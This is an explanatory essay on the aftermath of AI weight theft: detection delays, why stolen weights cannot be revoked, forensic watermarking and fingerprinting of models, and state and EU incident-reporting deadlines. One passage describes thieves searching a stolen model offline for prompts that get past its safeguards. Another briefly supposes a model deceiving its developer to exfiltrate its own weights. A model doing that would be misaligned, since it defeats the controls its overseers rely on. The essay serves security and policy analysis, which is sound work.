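A skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering the original file, so someone could misuse them without anybody knowing, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, which draws on an interview with two of the RAND study's authors. The unaltered file won't reveal the theft, but the company's records may still show the intruder's logins and transfers. Google reconstructed Linwei Ding's uploads 587 days after the first one because it still had his network history.

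Records like these are eventually deleted. A company that keeps logs for the usual 90 days and finds a spy after the median 122 days has lost the records of the first 32 days. If the spy worked as fast as Mandiant's red teams and copied the weights in the first week, the company will know that it had an intruder but not whether the weights were copied. It then has to choose between treating the model as stolen, which may be expensive and unnecessary, and hoping that it wasn't.

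### Can a company cancel stolen weights?

A company can disable a stolen password by changing it, because it owns the system that checks the password, but no system checks a set of weights before they run. RAND's word for the known leaks, "irreversibly", is therefore fair. RAND says that planning for the harm after a theft is important, but its study doesn't cover it.

An encrypted backup is one exception, because the thief can't use it without the key. A company that discovers the theft before the thief gets the key can still protect the model. It has to re-encrypt its own copies with a new key and then destroy every copy of the old one before the thief obtains it. Re-encrypting alone isn't enough, because the old key still opens the stolen file.

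Another exception is a thief who wants to learn how to beat a system that is still in use. SecurityWeek gives the example of a bank's fraud detection model, whose weights a criminal could use to learn how to avoid detection. If the bank knows about the theft, it can train a new model, which makes much of what the criminal learned out of date. Similarly, someone who steals a language model can search offline for requests that get past its safeguards, without the developer seeing the failed attempts, and then try the successful ones on the public service. A developer who knows about the theft can retrain the public version and watch for such requests. In both examples, early discovery helps protect the system the company still runs but does not change the thief's copy.

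### What limits the thief's use of the copy?

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this because its models run on a system it oversees. Users of open-weight models run the weights on their own hardware and can strip out the safety constraints. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". Someone who steals a closed model's weights is in the same position as these users.

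Attackers still need hardware to run a stolen model, but this is only a weak limit on small-scale misuse. A 1 TB model at 16 bits per parameter fits into the memory of 13 chips with 80 GB each, or four chips at 4 bits per parameter. Running it also takes some memory for the calculations. At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, $1 million buys 200 billion tokens, more than OpenAI's daily output when Sam Altman put it at 100 billion words. (RAND also converts the price to $0.0065 per word, but this must mean per thousand words.) Newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so a useful answer may now cost much more than this price suggests.

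A group that wants help with one weapon therefore needs little hardware, while a state that wants to automate research across hundreds of laboratories needs a great deal. A shortage of chips limits that state whether or not anyone has discovered the theft. Discovery helps only if someone acts on it, for example if governments tighten controls on chip sales to the country responsible or ask cloud companies to look for customers running the stolen model.

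A stolen model also loses value as better ones appear, and for many purposes it's worth almost nothing once anyone can download an equally good one. CBS News reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, admits its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but says it beats some closed frontier models in certain categories, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. Moonshot has an interest in this comparison, but if its claim is right, a thief with a slightly older closed model may have little advantage over someone with a free download, at least for some tasks.

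Stolen weights lose value as open models catch up, and discovering the theft after the copy is complete doesn't change how fast this happens. Suppose open models take twelve months to catch up with a new closed model. A thief who copies the weights in an hour on release day keeps an advantage for the whole year. If an egress limit stretches the copying to nine months, the thief has three months left. This loss of value is therefore a much stronger argument for slow connections than for fast detection.

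How much protection ageing gives also depends on what the stolen model would be used for. A rival company that wants to sell the best model on the market gains little from last year's. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after a better model comes out. A model that finds security flaws is somewhere in between, because the flaws it can find become rarer if defenders use newer models to find and fix them first.

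### Are states beyond reach?

A court can punish a thief who is still within its reach, so it helps to discover the theft before the thief leaves the country. Google found Ding's old uploads nine days before his flight to Beijing. If it had taken two weeks longer, Ding might have been in China with the files. Investigators may not know that an insider plans to leave.

The case also supports the pessimists. Prosecutors failed to prove that Ding knew he was helping the Chinese state, even though he was a named employee whose uploads were on record. It will be harder still to prove that hackers working abroad under false names are linked to a state. Even if a court convicted them, the state could keep the weights.

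If a state is behind the theft, governments can also impose sanctions, restrict exports, publicly name the responsible agency or retaliate in secret. MLex reported that Ding's company has come under sanctions. Such measures may deter later thefts if a state expects its victims to identify it and respond. For deterrence, proving who was responsible matters more than discovering the theft within hours. But proof depends on logs, passwords and traces that disappear over months, so a very late discovery weakens deterrence.

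Past cases give little reason to expect much from naming the culprits. Twelve years after Mandiant publicly attributed APT1 to the Chinese army, hackers with suspected links to China were still stealing source code. A company therefore can't count on exposure to protect its weights, although exposure may have stopped some operations without outsiders knowing, because a state doesn't announce that it has called one off.

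### Who else gains from knowing?

Discovering a theft afterwards helps the company most if the thief is still inside its network. If a company finishes a new model every six months, a spy who has just stolen one may wait for the next. Assuming a constant chance of detection and a median time to detection of 122 days, the spy has a 35% chance of still being there in six months. If the mean time is 393 days, as it was for the BRICKSTORM intruders, the chance is 63%, and the spy would steal another 1.7 models on average. If the median were 14 days, the company would lose the next model in fewer than one in 8,000 cases.

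These figures apply only if the company removes the spy once it discovers the theft. At one BRICKSTORM victim, the intruders installed another copy of their backdoor after the investigation had begun. Even so, the calculation is the clearest argument for discovering a theft quickly, because the company can still protect models it hasn't built yet.

The same intruder may be inside other AI companies. If the first victim tells its competitors how the thief got in, they can search their own systems and backups, as several BRICKSTORM victims did. A warning within days might reach one of them while the intruder is still slowly copying its weights.

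Discovering the theft quickly may also make it possible to stop the copy from spreading. A criminal may keep the weights on one rented server for a few days before selling them, and the police can seize that server. Once the criminal has sold several copies or posted a download link, seizing servers will no longer stop the spread. A state that wants an advantage over its rivals already has reason not to share the weights, so quick discovery does less to limit the spread in that case.

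Finally, governments and the developer can stop assuming that the developer's safeguards govern every use of the model. If the model can help with biological weapons, banning accounts is no longer enough, and a government might tighten checks on orders for dangerous genetic material. If it's good at finding security flaws, the developer could give the owners of important software early access to the original so they can find the flaws before the thief does. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, similarly argued in a July 2026 letter that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, though their aim was to persuade policymakers not to prohibit open weights.

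How much a delay in discovery matters depends on the defence. Attackers can exploit a flaw within hours, so a warning about a stolen hacking model loses much of its value within weeks. New rules for laboratories take months or years to introduce, and a government that learns of a theft a year late can still benefit from them.

### A date stamp in the weights

All of these responses are easier if the company can prove that a model it finds is its own. For this purpose, Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made.

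1. The company writes the time and the location, such as the data centre or server, as a message of 128 bits, and adds extra bits for correcting errors.
2. It picks weights at random in one layer of the model and nudges each one slightly up or down, so that many weights together carry each bit.
3. It chooses the nudges so that ordinary further training is unlikely to undo them. To do this, it runs a small batch of text through the layer, calculates the direction in which training would move the weights, and keeps the nudges at right angles to that direction.
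4. If a suspicious copy turns up, the company adds up the chosen weights with the right plus and minus signs and reads the message.

The nudges can be tiny because they add up faster than the natural variation in the weights. Let *σ* be the typical variation of a weight and *R* the number of weights that carry one bit. The size of each nudge is

*γ* = 6*σ* ÷ √*R*.

With 10,000 weights per bit, each nudge is 6% of *σ*. The nudges add up to 600*σ*, while the natural variation in the weights has random signs and typically adds up to only 100*σ*. The mark is six times as large as the noise whatever the number of weights per bit. A defender can find a slow leak in the same way, by adding up small excesses, although here the company is hiding the signal.

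The mark takes 0.1 seconds to calculate on an NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip, if the weights and data are already loaded. A company could therefore give every server its own mark and renew it every day. A copy stolen piece by piece would carry several dates, which would show roughly how long the copying took. The date is in the stolen file, so it can't expire after 90 days as a log can.

Brown and colleagues trained the marked layer further on 1.2 million tokens to see whether the message survived. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits changed, and the error correction recovered the whole message. The margin may be thin, because the code's 64 check bits normally correct about seven wrong bits. An error rate of 3% means about six wrong bits if the company stores only the message and the check bits (192 bits), but about 15, too many to correct, if it stores the full 511-bit code.

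The test was also much gentler than what a thief would do. In the same paper, Brown and colleagues repaired a compressed model with a billion tokens of training, over 800 times as many as they used to test the watermark. They don't report whether the mark survives compression and repair together, and they say they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. A thief who took the same layer from two servers could average the two copies, which would weaken both marks. Brown and colleagues call the watermark "both effective and cheap" in their summary. Their experiment supports "cheap", but it supports "effective" only against a thief who doesn't know about the mark or doesn't try to remove it.

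### Recognising a model without a mark

A company that gets hold of the suspected weights may not need a watermark to recognise them, since it still has the original and can compare the two. The mark's main contribution is the date and the server. Comparison can also work after a thief has trained the model further, because the new version usually keeps much of the old one's structure. Researchers call such lasting characteristics a model's fingerprint, and they can use them to tell which family of models a new one belongs to. (These are not the file fingerprints that data loss prevention software uses.)

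If the thief sells access to the model but keeps the weights private, the company can't read a watermark or compare files. It can only prompt the thief's model and look for patterns typical of its own, such as the same rare mistakes or the same answers to nonsense. This evidence is weaker, because another company may have trained its model on the original model's answers, which could produce the same patterns without any theft of weights. Brown and colleagues note that models trained this way typically perform significantly worse than the original. A suspect model that shares the original's patterns and is just as capable therefore deserves a closer look, though the match still wouldn't prove theft. The thief can also train the model to remove its most recognisable patterns.

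None of these methods helps if the thief never exposes the model. An intelligence service can run the weights on an isolated network, where outsiders can't see the weights or the answers, only what the service does with them. A company that finds no recognisable copy therefore can't assume its weights are safe. The methods work best against rival companies and careless criminals, who need customers and are also the easiest thieves for courts to reach.

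### How soon does a company have to report a theft?

Two American states and the European Union have set deadlines for reporting AI incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report due within | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Clock starts when | the company discovers the incident | the company establishes, or has good reason to believe, that it happened | the company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
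| Covers a weight theft that hurts nobody | no | no | apparently yes |
| Status in October 2026 | in force since 1 January 2026 | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | final since July 2025, voluntary |

The two state laws cover much less weight theft than their deadlines suggest. The text of SB 53 in the AI law database AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, uses the same words. If a foreign state copied a company's best model, the company wouldn't have to report it under this heading until someone was injured or killed as a result. A model that exfiltrated its own weights could count under a different heading if it deceived its developer to get past the controls and in doing so showed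 a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

An earlier version of New York's law went further, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It listed unauthorised access to the weights among the events that could suggest a risk of critical harm, and would have given companies 72 hours to report it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments aligned the law with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York kept its 72-hour deadline but adopted California's narrower definition. Both states also require a company to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

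The rules may change again. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points to a conflict with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state laws with a single federal one. Both states already allow their regulators to accept reports made under a federal rule instead, if that rule is roughly as strict or stricter.

The EU Code of Practice, which helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is the only one of the three that names weight theft as a reason to report without requiring an injury. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, as copied on the website of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists the exfiltration of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach and defines exfiltration to include unauthorised access as well as transfer. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. After the first report, the company has to send an update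 at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures and repaired the harm "if possible", so it can close the case while the thief still has the weights.

However, signing the Code is voluntary, and the law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. The first report may also contain little. It should give the incident's start and end dates and the chain of events, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the duty as "to report what is known". A company whose logs have expired can comply by writing that it doesn't know when the theft began.

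A report to a government also doesn't necessarily warn anyone else. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain the contents of California's incident reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor will see the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed. California will publish anonymous summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028. New York's regulator may pass a report on to other government bodies, but the law doesn't require it to alert other AI companies that might have the same intruder.

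All three deadlines run from when the company learns or suspects that something has happened, so they don't shorten dwell time. If a spy goes unnoticed for 122 days and the company then takes all the time it is allowed, it would report on day 125 under a 72-hour deadline, day 127 under a five-day one and day 137 under a 15-day one. A spy who copied the weights in the first week would have had them for nearly four months before the earliest of these reports. The deadlines may also give companies a reason not to look too hard, since they never have to report a theft that nobody discovers.

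Both state laws could also affect detection, because they require large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer and how they identify serious incidents. In New York, a company that breaks its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. If a company promised in its framework to detect large outgoing transfers within ten minutes, the promise would be enforceable. But neither law requires companies to specify a detection time, and the risk of a penalty discourages them from doing so.
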